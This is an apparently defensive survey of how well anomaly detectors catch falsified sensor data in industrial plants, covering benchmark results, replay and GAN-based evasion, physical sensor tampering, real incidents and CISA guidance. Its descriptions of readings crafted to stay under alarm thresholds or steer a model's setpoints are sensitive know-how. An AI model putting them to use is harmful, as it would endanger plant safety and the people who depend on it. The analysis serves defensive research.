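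The loop appears to be Argonne's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL). *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. METL pumps molten sodium through test vessels to reproduce conditions in the cooling system of a sodium-cooled reactor. A "cold trap" removes oxide and other impurities from the sodium. METL has no nuclear core, and its flows and pressures are lower than a reactor's, but it has the same kinds of thermocouples, level sensors and pressure gauges.

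Blakely derived nine attack patterns, which the study calls disturbances, from an analysis of how the loop's control could fail:

- **Coordinated thermocouples:** several temperature readings move together so that the pattern across them stays plausible.
- **Flow oscillation:** flow readings swing up and down.
- **Operator mimicry:** setpoints change slightly and rarely, as if an operator had adjusted them.
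- **Oscillatory instability:** a control loop appears to become unstable.
- **Physics-consistent change:** related channels shift together so that their physical relationship still holds.
- **Physics violation:** sensors report fixed values outside their usual range.
- **Loss of precision:** readings gradually become coarser and noisier.
- **Replay:** earlier readings take the place of live ones.
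- **Sensor drift:** readings drift slowly, with occasional gaps.

Each pattern describes instruments by their role, such as "the flow that oscillates" or "a pressure that should respond". A separate file for each process assigns real channels to these roles. Two disturbances, coordinated thermocouples and physics violation, need equipment that TEP lacks, so only seven disturbances ran on both processes. All seven changed temperatures, pressures, flows, levels or the commands that drive them, and none changed readings from TEP's chemical analyzers, which makes the two processes more comparable than their names suggest.

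### How large a change each tier allows

Every disturbance came in four severity tiers. For each channel, Blakely determined an admissible range, mostly from the values the channel had taken in the past. A random draw within that range sets the size of the disturbance:

x = ℓ + S · b, with b drawn from a Beta(α, β) distribution

Here ℓ is the bottom of the range, *S* is its width, and *b* lies between 0 and 1. The parameters α and β determine which values are likely. For one TEP channel they are about 54 and 44 at tier 1, 4.4 and 3.6 at tier 2, and 0.44 and 0.36 at tier 3.

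If that channel were a temperature with an admissible range of 100 to 200 °C, its average would be 155 °C. Tier 1 would draw values with a standard deviation of 5 °C around this average, much like the channel's normal variation. At tier 2, the standard deviation would be about 17 °C. Tier 3 would mostly draw values close to 100 or 200 °C.

| Tier | What the attacker is assumed to know or accept | What a fixed limit alarm can catch |
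|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knows the range of past readings | Nothing |
| 2 | Also knows the physics and how channels are linked | Nothing |
| 3 | Is willing to operate at the limits | Changes that leave the range |
| 4 | Knows nothing and ignores the limits | Changes that leave the range |

Blakely's main results use tier 2, where the changes are often far from normal operation but never cross a limit, so a plant needs another detector to catch them. Even at the higher tiers, a limit alarm helped less than the table suggests. It never raised a false alarm on the plant, but its median detection rate across eight disturbances was zero up to tier 3 and 11% at tier 4.

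### The false-alarm budget

Before looking at any results, Blakely fixed the false-alarm rate at which to compare the detectors. The rate translates into a daily workload:

false alarms per day = decisions per day × false-positive rate

Both datasets have one reading every 30 seconds. A detector that decides on every reading makes 86,400 / 30 = 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day and a rate of 1% about 29. At other sampling rates, the same percentages would produce different daily totals.

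| One decision every | Decisions per day | False alarms at 0.1% | False alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 86,400 | 86 | 864 |
| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 3 | 29 |
| 10 minutes | 144 | 1 a week | 1.4 |

The 10-minute row is close to the case of one detector in the study, a recurrent network (LSTM) that forecasts the next readings. It produced about a twentieth as many scores as a detector that scores each reading. Having fewer scores reduces the number of false alarms but makes the test stricter. In a test with about 11,500 normal readings, a 0.1% budget allows 11 false alarms. With a twentieth as many scores, it allows none, so a single odd moment in normal operation can raise the threshold enough that the detector misses most attacks.

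Blakely measured detection as the share of altered readings that a detector flags within this budget. A low share does not always mean that the attack goes unnoticed. An hour contains 120 readings, so a detector that flags 12% of them raises about 14 alarms during a one-hour attack, compared with one false alarm about every eight hours in normal operation. Most operators would notice the difference. But if all the flags occurred in a few of the simulated attacks, the others would pass without any alarm, and the averages do not show how the flags were spread across attacks.

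### Detection rates on the plant and the simulator

Blakely compared 11 detectors from four families. Two of the four classical detectors, principal component analysis (PCA) and Hotelling's T², use the usual correlations between channels. The other two are an isolation forest and a change-point detector, which looks for sudden changes. The neural detectors are an autoencoder and the LSTM. Two dependency detectors monitor statistical links between channels, and three causal detectors try to learn which channels influence which others.

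The table gives each family's best result at tier 2 and a 0.1% budget, first on the plant and then on TEP. It leaves out the causal detector PCMCI+, which produced too few distinct scores to measure at this budget. It also leaves out replay, on which every family scored zero on both processes.

| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated thermocouples | 1.00 / – | 0.12 / – | 0.02 / – | 1.00 / – |
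| Flow oscillation | 0.06 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.34 | 0.00 / 0.84 | 0.04 / 1.00 |
| Operator mimicry | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.65 / 1.00 |
| Oscillatory instability | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.02 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Physics-consistent change | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 0.41 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.09 / 0.83 |
| Physics violation | 1.00 / – | 0.10 / – | 0.02 / – | 0.00 / – |
| Loss of precision | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.07 / 1.00 |
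| Sensor drift | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 1.00 |

On the plant, the neural detectors flagged at most 12% of altered readings for any disturbance. For sensor drift, the best neural result fell from 100% on the simulator to 10% on the plant. An operator who chose a neural detector for its TEP scores could find that it performs far worse on real equipment.

The classical family held up much better. On the plant, it flagged every altered reading in seven of the nine disturbances. Of the seven disturbances that were also run on TEP, only flow oscillation became harder to detect on the plant. The drop from simulator to plant therefore mostly affects the more complex detectors. In April, *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Blakely, 2026) proposed testing eight detectors, which did not include PCA, Hotelling's T² or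 the isolation forest. Its working hypothesis was that small, plausible changes would escape all the main types of detector, however well engineers tuned them. The later results contradict this for most of the nine disturbances.

These figures are the best in each family, chosen after the test, but an operator has to choose a detector beforehand. Picking the best result also favours the larger family, since there are four classical detectors and only two neural ones. The causal and neural results were also less stable. Blakely trained each detector five times, and six of the table's entries, all causal or neural, would move by more than 0.06 if one of the five runs were left out.

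Hartung and colleagues, unlike Blakely, found that neural detectors worked best. On the pilot plant, several of them beat all the classical detectors in every scenario, and the best neural score averaged 0.62, compared with 0.56 for the best classical one. The comparison favours neural detectors because it included 26 of them and only four classical ones. Hartung and colleagues also allowed up to 24 hours to tune each method, whereas Blakely did not tune the neural networks. The two studies also measured different things. A detector can have a good F1 score at a threshold that no operator would accept and still fail when limited to three false alarms a day. The question will stay open until someone tests tuned neural detectors on the same plant with a fixed limit on false alarms, but a PCA detector requires so few resources that any trial could include one.

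### Blind spots of a single detector

On the plant, the change-point detector did not distinguish readings altered by the physics-consistent disturbance from normal ones at any tier, which shows why one good detector is not enough. The detector's score depends on how quickly readings change, and the disturbance adds a constant, so the differences between successive readings stay the same. For example, adding 0.10 m to tank levels of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.00 m gives 2.10, 2.11 and 2.10 m.

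The change-point detector did even worse on sensors that reported a fixed value. A working sensor's readings always fluctuate a little, so frozen readings vary less than normal, and the detector rated them as less suspicious than genuine ones. PCA, which compares the values themselves, separated frozen readings from genuine ones perfectly. Yet the change-point detector was also perfect on four other disturbances. A plant that combines detectors should therefore choose ones that measure different properties of the data.

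Causal detectors add another kind of measurement, but their computing time grows so steeply with the number of channels that Blakely limited them to between 20 and 30. PCMCI+ could not finish learning from even 20 channels within 30 minutes. A detector cannot react to a disturbance on channels it does not receive, so these limits may explain some of the low scores on the 143-channel plant.

### Whether the simulator predicts the best detector

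Detection rates on TEP did not predict the rates on the plant, but they partly indicated which detectors would do relatively well. Blakely ranked the detectors on both processes and compared the two orders with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Across all four tiers, τ was 0.54 at the 0.1% budget, and about 22% of detector pairs were in opposite order.

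The evidence for this agreement is weak. τ averaged 0.47 over five budgets from 0.1% to 5%, and random relabelling of the detectors produced an average at least this high about once in 41 tries. When Blakely used only tier 2, the average fell to 0.23, which chance could easily explain. Blakely therefore claims a positive association but not statistical significance.

The order changed more between disturbances on the same process (median τ of 0.42 on the plant and 0.48 on TEP) than between the two processes for the same disturbance (0.60). An operator can therefore use a simulator to help narrow down the candidates, provided the test covers several kinds of attack, but has to estimate the detection rate from the plant's own data.

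### Why replay went undetected

No detector in Blakely's study flagged replayed readings at tier 2 on either process. This seems to contradict Erba and colleagues' finding that replaying only some of BATADAL's channels could raise a detector's recall above its original 0.60, but the two tests differ in several ways.

| | Erba and colleagues | Blakely |
|---|---|---|
| Channels replayed | Various numbers, up to all 43 on BATADAL and all 82 on WADI | Not named |
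| What happens in the process during the replay | An attacker is disturbing it | It runs normally |
| Source of the replayed readings | The same time of day, one or more days earlier | An earlier period |
| Readings that count towards detection | All readings during the attack | Only the replayed readings |
| False-alarm rate | About 1% | At most 0.1% |

The most important difference is that Erba and colleagues used replay to hide live sabotage, while Blakely replaced normal readings with other normal readings. The effects of the sabotage still showed on the channels that were not replayed. Blakely's test had no sabotage, so the only possible traces were the points where the recording began and ended, and any mismatch between the replayed and live channels.

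On a steady process, the mismatch between old readings and live ones can be very small. If a temperature has stayed at 200 °C all day, a recording from the morning also matches the afternoon's readings. Blakely classified 96.4% of the sodium loop's recorded segments as steady operation. A water network, by contrast, follows a daily cycle in which tanks fill and pumps switch on and off, so old readings soon conflict with live ones.

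The choice of channels could matter just as much. When Erba and colleagues replayed every channel, recall fell to zero or nearly zero, as in Blakely's study. If Blakely's replay also covered all the closely related channels, the two studies agree. If it covered only one or two channels, the lack of any alarm is more surprising and is stronger evidence that the loop was steady.

The way Blakely sampled normal readings also made replay harder to detect. For replay, unlike the other disturbances, the normal readings included the unaltered part of the attacked hour. Some detectors give one score to a whole window, so if a window contains both replayed and unaltered readings, a threshold low enough to catch the replayed ones also produces false alarms on the unaltered ones. A few such alarms are enough to exceed the false-alarm limit of 0.1%.

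An earlier Argonne study, *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025), had more success against replay. Its detectors reached an average AUC of 0.643 on replay, and the LSTM did best. The AUC is the probability that an altered reading gets a higher score than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance. A detector with an AUC of 0.643 could still miss every altered reading if only 0.1% of normal readings may trigger a false alarm, because an altered reading can outscore most normal readings without outscoring 99.9% of them.

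However, the 2025 figures need caution. That paper covers 300 experiments with 15 attack scenarios, while the Argonne report from a few months earlier covers 243 experiments with 12. For each of the four detectors, the average AUC is exactly the same in both, although adding 57 experiments should have changed at least one of the averages.

Neither Blakely nor Erba and colleagues tested whether replaying a few named channels can hide real sabotage, which is the most important case for a plant running steadily. Until someone tests it, an operator of such a plant should assume that the replay can succeed. Erba and colleagues also assumed that the SCADA system never sends commands to check whether readings respond. A small, deliberate change to a setpoint would be such a check, because replayed readings would not respond to it.

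### Limits of the plant comparison

Blakely altered existing recordings, so the controllers never reacted to a false reading or a changed command. In a real attack, their reactions could spread the disturbance to other channels and make it easier to notice, or cancel part of it. The poisoning tests on a running TEP simulation showed how strong such reactions can be. Blakely could also have run TEP with active controllers but did not.

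None of the attacks was designed to evade a particular detector. An attacker who knows that a plant uses PCA could choose changes that fit the correlations PCA models, and the classical detectors' perfect scores would no longer apply. The evasion methods of Erba and colleagues, which hid every manipulation in a short live test on the WADI testbed, are a stronger threat than any of the nine disturbances.

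The test periods also lie inside the training period, so each detector had already learned from the unaltered version of the hours in which it had to find an attack. Blakely set the thresholds on the same data. This overlap may affect neural networks differently from classical methods, because networks can fit their training data more closely, but Blakely did not measure the effect. All the detectors would probably raise more false alarms in use than they did in the tests. As instruments age and operating conditions change, a threshold that caused three false alarms a day in the recorded months could cause many more later.

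Comparing one simulator with one plant cannot show why detection fell. The cause could be real noise, the larger number of channels or the different process. A shared setting can also affect the two unequally, since four of the detectors average the 30 most suspicious channels at each moment, which is more than half of TEP's channels but only a fifth of the plant's. The tiers also differ in severity between the two processes, because each process's past readings determine how far a disturbance may go.

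The plant data contain no segments that Blakely classified as startup, shutdown or trouble. Blakely expects neural detectors to do better during these phases, when the normal relationships between channels change and a fixed statistical model no longer fits. The study did not test this, so its results apply to plants that run steadily for months and not to those that often switch products.

### Physical interference with a factory ventilator

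An attacker who can reach the equipment does not need network access. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025) interfered with a ventilator in a working fibre factory in Greece. Unlike Blakely's disturbances, this interference reached the data through the real sensor while the machine was running.

The ventilator has a 7.5 kW motor with a vibration sensor on the housing. Four fault-diagnosis models received seven values every minute: four measures of vibration plus the motor's speed, temperature and current. Each one classified the ventilator's condition as normal operation, a bearing fault, an unbalanced impeller or a cracked support. The researchers made five changes during scheduled production stops. The table shows how the most accurate model, a 50-layer convolutional network, most often classified each change.

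| Intervention | Does it change the machine? | Most frequent diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor moved by 5 mm and turned by about 15° | No | Normal, 50.4% |
| One bolt of the motor base loosened | Yes | Cracked support, 66.9% |
| New bearing fitted to a worn shaft | Yes | Normal, 68.7% |
| Bolts of the bearing cover loosened | Yes | Bearing fault, 61.2% |
| Small magnet attached to the impeller | Yes | Unbalanced impeller, 89.3% |

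Only the first intervention is strictly an attack on sensor data. The machine was healthy, but about half of the diagnoses reported a fault, including 35.8% that reported a cracked support. Moving a sensor by 5 mm could therefore cause needless inspections or a shutdown. The study did not test whether a displaced sensor can hide a real fault, which would be more dangerous.

The other four interventions created real mechanical problems, so a fault diagnosis is not necessarily a mistake. A magnet unbalances an impeller, and a diagnosis of imbalance would send a maintenance crew to the right place. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues nevertheless count it as the model's most severe confusion. Their index averages the largest share in each row, which gives 67% for this model, and they take a lower value to mean greater robustness. By this measure, a model that recognised the added weight every time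 would look less robust than one that guessed. The worn shaft is more worrying because the model reported normal operation in more than two thirds of the samples despite a badly fitted bearing.

As a defence, the researchers trained a new classifier, a random forest, on the network's learned features, using labelled data from both faults and interventions. It reached 96.5% accuracy. The test samples appear to come from the same interventions as the training samples, so the result shows that the classifier can recognise tampering it was trained on, on this one ventilator. A sensor moved in another direction, or mounted on another machine, could produce a different vibration pattern, and few plants could collect labelled examples of each possibility.

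## Recorded incidents and surveys of operators

Outside the laboratory, attackers have falsified industrial readings mainly to deceive people. Most recorded attacks with physical effects used simpler methods.

### Falsified readings in real attacks

The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that destroyed uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility and was discovered in 2010. It changed the centrifuges' speed through the PLCs while the operators' screens showed normal values. The speed changes did the damage, and the false readings kept the operators from stopping it. Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), write that the centrifuges failed without apparent cause. Cary and Cebul knew of no other reported attack that had stayed hidden so long or done so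 much gradual damage.

More recent cases were cruder. The advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA and others, April 2026, updated July 2026) warns of intruders who manipulated the data on operators' and SCADA displays and tampered with the PLCs' project files, which hold the control programs. A few victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss, but because the intruders did both, these losses don't show how much harm false displays can do alone.

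In May 2026, US officials suspected Iranian hackers of breaking into the gauges that measure fuel in gas station tanks. *US officials suspect Iranian hackers breached tank readers at US gas stations* (Gokmen, 2026), which relays reporting by CNN, reports that the hackers changed some displayed readings but not the fuel itself, and probably caused no physical damage. The officials worried that such access could hide a leak. Hindustan Times' *Is Iran hacking US fuel systems?* overstates the risk by claiming that a leak hidden this way would be impossible to detect. Suppose a tank holds 20,000 litres, the station sells 5,000 and another 200 leak out. If the attacker sets the gauge to 15,000, it matches the sales records, but a dipstick still shows 14,800.

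The clearest physical damage from false measurements happened at sea. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) describes a container ship that ran aground in the Red Sea and a bulk carrier that hit rocks near the Russian port of Ust-Luga, both because of false position signals. Elsewhere it attributes the Red Sea grounding to jamming, which blocks the signal and is easier for a crew to notice than a believable false position. Either way, the attackers interfered by radio without having to break into the ship's network, so these cases provide little evidence of how hard it is to falsify readings inside a plant.

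None of these accounts describes an attempt to mislead an AI model. Tom Sego, head of the security vendor BlastWave, says in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) that attackers already poison models meant to automate industrial networks, but he names no case. The incidents are evidence that intruders falsify readings, but experiments such as the live concealment test on the WADI testbed are needed to learn how a plant's model would respond.

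### Counting attacks with physical effects

Ginter and colleagues found 57 attacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. They compile the count each year for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells hardware that isolates industrial networks, together with the incident database ICS STRIVE. The count includes deliberate, publicly known attacks that had a physical effect, such as a production delay, even if they did not reach the plant's control systems. For example, an apparent ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped its UK factories for over a month.

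In earlier years, attackers had directly compromised control equipment in roughly 30% of cases. At the same rate, they would have done so in about 17 of the 57 attacks in 2025. Nobody can check this estimate, because 65% of the public reports contain too little detail to tell how the attack affected operations. The number of attacks that falsified sensor readings is even less certain.

Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, praises the count for including the data on each incident but warns against reading trends into it. Ginter and colleagues emphasise that attacks by states and politically motivated hackers doubled, which Peterson points out was a rise from 7 to 14. Attacks by states fell from 6 to 3, while those by politically motivated hackers rose from 1 to 11. Known ransomware attacks fell from 45 to 23, which accounts for most of the overall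 decline.

A count of incidents also does not show how large each one was. Three of the attacks in 2024 hit 600, 200 and 156 sites, but each counts as one incident, the same as an attack on a single small power station.

### Simpler ways to cause harm

An intruder who can rewrite a plant's readings can often cause harm more directly. In October 2026, attackers reset the target temperature of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets to 50 °C. A store manager quoted in ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* thinks the attack began at about 11 p.m. Staff learned of it at 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the stock room flooded because the heat had set off the sprinklers. The head of the Intermarché chain expected national losses in the tens of millions of euros.

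A similar wave hit supermarkets in at least nine other countries at the start of November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (2026). The temperature alarms worked in Belgium, where managers received a text message at around 4 a.m., about two hours after the attack apparently began, according to ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C*. That was too late to save much of the food, so false readings would have gained the attackers little.

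Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe's Supermarkets* notes that someone with access to a refrigeration controller may also be able to change its alarm settings. Changing them is another way to delay detection, and the attacker does not need to know what normal readings look like.

Even attackers with plenty of time may choose a crude method. In December 2025, Russian intruders attacked more than 30 small wind and solar sites in Poland. They had entered the networks months earlier and had administrative control of the sites' firewalls. They used this access to erase or corrupt the software of control devices, but the power stayed on. In two smaller incidents, activists opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam and stopped a small Polish hydroelectric plant through controls exposed to the internet.

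Ginter and colleagues explain such choices by arguing that a sophisticated tool loses its value once defenders have seen it, so even a state will use the least valuable tool that achieves its aim.

Complex attacks are also more likely to fail. Cary and Cebul found that earlier industrial attacks had required up to seven months inside the target, and several still went wrong:

- In 2014, spying software called Havex reportedly caused an emergency shutdown by accident, which exposed it.
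- In 2016, Russian military hackers briefly blacked out part of Kyiv but failed to disable the grid's protective equipment.
- In 2017, a programming error in malware at a Saudi oil and gas plant made the safety system shut the plant down before the attackers could do physical damage.

Hiding an attack with false readings adds another step that can fail, and few intruders have a reason to take that risk. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argues in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that criminal groups want money and have little interest in physical harm, while states must fear retaliation.

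By these arguments, most plants are more likely to face ransomware or direct changes to settings than adversarial attacks on sensor data. An operator whose PLCs are reachable from the internet gains more from disconnecting them than from making a fault-diagnosis model more robust.

### When false readings are worth the effort

The supermarket attackers needed only a few hours at night. Concealment is useful when the damage takes longer than the operators need to respond. If an attacker makes a process waste €1,000 of energy an hour and operators notice after two hours, the loss is €2,000. If false readings hide the waste for six months, the loss is about €4.4 million. An attacker who wants a lasting, deniable effect therefore has a reason to do the extra work of faking readings.

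Cary and Cebul compare showing operators false readings with shutting down their screens. A blank screen reveals the attack at once, so the attacker has to do the damage quickly. False readings can give the attacker more time, but they have to change realistically when an operator issues a command, since an unresponsive system may prompt an investigation.

A second weakness in the sceptics' argument is its assumption that someone who can alter readings can also move valves or change setpoints. This was true of the supermarket controllers, but elsewhere an intruder may control only the connection that carries readings from the PLCs to a cloud service. If the service only displays a diagnosis, the intruder can mislead people. But if it hosts a model that sends setpoints back, the intruder can control the equipment indirectly, by choosing readings that make the model send a harmful setpoint.

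A limit on permitted setpoints would reduce this danger. It would have blocked the command to heat a freezer to 50 °C, and it would block the same command from a model. It would not block a setpoint that is within the limits but wrong for the conditions at the time.

False readings can also steer a conventional controller. Cary and Cebul describe a 2017 experiment with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produced false sensor readings and a second tried to detect them. Training continued until the readings stayed below the real detector's alarm threshold. In a gas pipeline testbed, falsely low pressure readings made the controller raise the pressure beyond safe limits without triggering an alarm. In a water treatment testbed, the method changed the quality of the treated water.

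The method has two limits. A more sensitive detector may catch any change large enough to cause harm, particularly if the process normally runs far from unsafe conditions. The attack also affects only the equipment under one PLC. An attacker targeting several PLCs would have to coordinate them, and the extra messages between machines might attract attention.

### Attackers who study the process

An attacker has to know how a process behaves to falsify its readings convincingly, and that has been a major obstacle. Dragos reported in *Launched: 9th Annual Dragos OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) that intruders had gone beyond gaining access and were mapping control loops. Dragos sells monitoring and incident response to industrial operators, so it benefits from concern about such attacks, but it also sees intrusions that never become public.

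Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports that several state-aligned groups identified the workstations that engineers use to program PLCs, and copied configuration and alarm files. An intruder can learn from an alarm file how far a reading may move before someone reacts, information that a hidden attack requires. The files would also help an intruder who only wanted to shut the plant down, so the thefts are not evidence of a plan to falsify readings.

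Machine learning can replace some of this study. Cary and Cebul describe researchers who trained a model of a water treatment testbed using only data from its historian. A second algorithm then tried combinations of settings on the model and found 27 attacks that made a simulated tank overflow. The attacks also worked on the real testbed, although it had no separate mechanical protection that might have prevented damage. Cary and Cebul recommend guarding the historian more closely, partly because someone who steals its data can rehearse an attack without setting off alarms.

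In 2020, Cary and Cebul expected this to make "the good attackers better" without helping less skilled ones, because an attacker would still have to steal the data, place the malware and understand the equipment. Part of that judgement now looks outdated. In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts that break into a widely used series of Siemens PLCs. TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* quotes the agencies as saying that such scripts greatly reduce the expertise and time an attacker needs.

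According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, the attackers also used their access to read data from the PLCs and learn about the plants in preparation for later changes. The warning shows that AI helps intruders get in and avoid notice, but not that it already helps them produce believable readings for a whole process. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that AI could let almost any determined attacker learn about control loops from public drawings and manuals. That concern is reasonable, but it is still a prediction. Easier access also makes direct sabotage easier, so it doesn't by itself make false readings the better choice.

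### How many plants have exposed models

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, presented a survey in October 2026 that asked operators about AI. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the systems already in operation, 26% could send values or commands to the plant's controls, usually via the cloud. Respondents did not know whether a further 26% could do so.

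If the 26% applied to the whole 37%, about 10% of organisations would have a model that can write to the controls. Including those who were unsure would raise the figure to 19%. The true shares are probably lower, because some of the 37% had only pilot projects.

The uncertainty arises because an AI system often combines a model from one company, a cloud service from another and equipment from a third. SANS found that no single party documents whether the combined system can send commands. An operator who doesn't know this cannot tell whether a false reading would lead to a wrong message on a screen or a wrong valve position.

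These figures deserve some caution. Neither SANS Institute's announcement of the results, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), nor Help Net Security gives a sample size, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. The security vendor OPSWAT sponsored the presentation and supplied one of the two speakers.

The July survey that Nozomi Networks published with BlastWave covers AI used for security, including attack detectors. About 32% of respondents reported using AI for network monitoring and anomaly detection. Just over a third had controls to protect their AI tools from manipulation, but only 7.6% were very confident in them, based on testing. Only 11.9% had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. Both sponsors sell industrial security products and profit if operators feel unprepared, but the low figure for mapping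 is consistent with the uncertainty that SANS found.

### What surveys and incident counts miss

People who answer a security survey may care more about security than those who ignore it, or may have had a recent attack. Their answers also depend on their job. In a separate SANS survey on industrial security, every security leader expected their plant to keep running if the company's office network failed completely. Among the 696 practitioners, only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) notes that the group of leaders was smaller, so the comparison is only rough.

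The wording of survey questions also matters. In the AI survey, 58% of respondents said that in the past year they had seen adaptive malware designed to evade detection. In the survey of practitioners, only 34% reported any incident. The two groups differ, but 58% is clearly not the share of plants that suffered such an attack. "Seen" may include malware that a filter blocked.

The second survey also indicates that many incidents never become public. About 237 of its 696 respondents (34%) reported an incident, and 72% of incidents caused downtime. If each had one incident, that would be about 170 cases of downtime, three times Waterfall's worldwide count for 2025. The comparison is loose because the periods differ, several respondents may work for the same company, and "downtime" can refer to a computer rather than a production line.

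Neither incident records nor operator surveys can include an attack that nobody noticed. Waterfall sensibly excludes equipment failures, but a well-hidden attack looks like one. Stuxnet would not have met Waterfall's criteria while it remained secret. Victims do notice ransomware, because the attacker has to ask them for money.

Suppose 100 ransomware attacks and 100 hidden manipulations harm plants in one year. Victims recognise all of the ransomware attacks but only 5% of the manipulations, and they publish 40% of the incidents they recognise. The public record then contains 40 ransomware attacks and 2 manipulations. It would also contain 2 manipulations if only 5 had occurred and victims had recognised them all. A low count alone is therefore not enough to tell whether manipulations are rare, or common but usually unrecognised.

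Better monitoring would narrow the range, but many plants lack it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that 13% of the practitioners surveyed claimed full visibility across their office and industrial networks. Of the incidents they detected, only 41% were found within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years. When intruders broke into a US utility in May 2025, responders had too few records from the neighbouring networks to determine whether the intruders had moved towards the control systems.

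## How to estimate the threat before an AI model is integrated

Operators cannot use incident records to determine how likely an attack on a model's sensor data is, so they have to base most of the estimate on the plant. They need to know which readings the model receives, who could falsify them and how the process would respond. This work is least expensive before the model goes into service.

### Why the estimate should come first

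The benchmark tests of fault-diagnosis models and attack detectors showed that a model's accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to how it behaves under attack. Ghosh and colleagues therefore call robustness tests essential before an operator deploys a learned detector in a safety-critical plant.

A live plant is a bad place for a first test. Pen Test Partners, a security testing firm, warns that network traffic can overwhelm some very old PLCs and that systems controlling a live process need the most caution. The US Department of Energy funded Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Safe Active Scanning for Energy Delivery Systems*, which scanned 38 devices on three testbeds to study the effects. The International Society of Automation's *Building a Resilient World* advises operators to treat a security test as itself a risk to production. Pen Test Partners maintains that careful live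 testing is possible, but testing an AI model goes further than scanning a network because it feeds in false readings, which will move real valves if a PLC or a model acts on them.

Late changes are also expensive. Blakely notes that a detector has to be retrained and requalified at every new facility, and that qualification is especially burdensome in regulated industries. An operator who finds a weakness after approval may have to pay for part of that work again.

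The same applies to write access (the model's ability to send values to the controls) and to the fallback that takes over when the model fails. At the design stage, engineers can leave out a connection or keep the old control logic in the PLC. Later, they may have to rebuild a control loop that already depends on the model. A manual fallback can also weaken over time. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand.

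### What the December 2025 guidance asks of operators

CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published their voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025. The first question for operators is whether the plant needs AI or whether an established technology would do the job. NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, summarises the advice as integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

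The agencies prefer designs where the plant pushes data out to the AI system, so the system has no standing connection into the plant network. An intruder who takes over the AI service then has no easy route to the PLCs. This design does not protect against readings that were already false when they left the plant, and a model that issues setpoints still needs some route back into the plant network.

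Testing should begin on dedicated test equipment, with simple simulations that engineers can repeat quickly. More realistic tests with real controllers follow, and the model is installed in the production plant only after it has done well enough in those tests.

The agencies urge caution with models that influence control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and defined points at which a person must step in. Staff should learn to check the model's output against other instruments or their own senses. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

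Operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should include the AI system's failure modes in their safety procedures and incident plans, and keep the ability to switch off AI features that a vendor has built into its equipment.

The guidance says a threat model should include adversarial inputs and data poisoning, but it does not describe an attacker, limit how far readings may be falsified, specify a test or set a pass mark. In its fictional example, an operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. False alarms need only be "rare", and the only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could do far more damage than early replacement. The example requires the operator to protect the collected data and log any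 changes to it, but it does not consider sensor readings that were false before the system collected them.

An operator who follows the agencies' guidance faithfully still has to find the numbers elsewhere. The guidance covers every sector from dams to factories, so it could hardly give one tolerance for all of them. The agencies also acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office IT.

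### IEC 62443 and the NIST taxonomy

IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, is an established framework that helps to describe the attacker. According to ISA, part 3-2 covers risk assessment, the first phase of the standards' security lifecycle. Engineers divide the plant into zones (groups of equipment with common security needs) and conduits (the permitted connections between zones). Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* explains that if old equipment cannot reach the required security level, the operator can add compensating measures around it.

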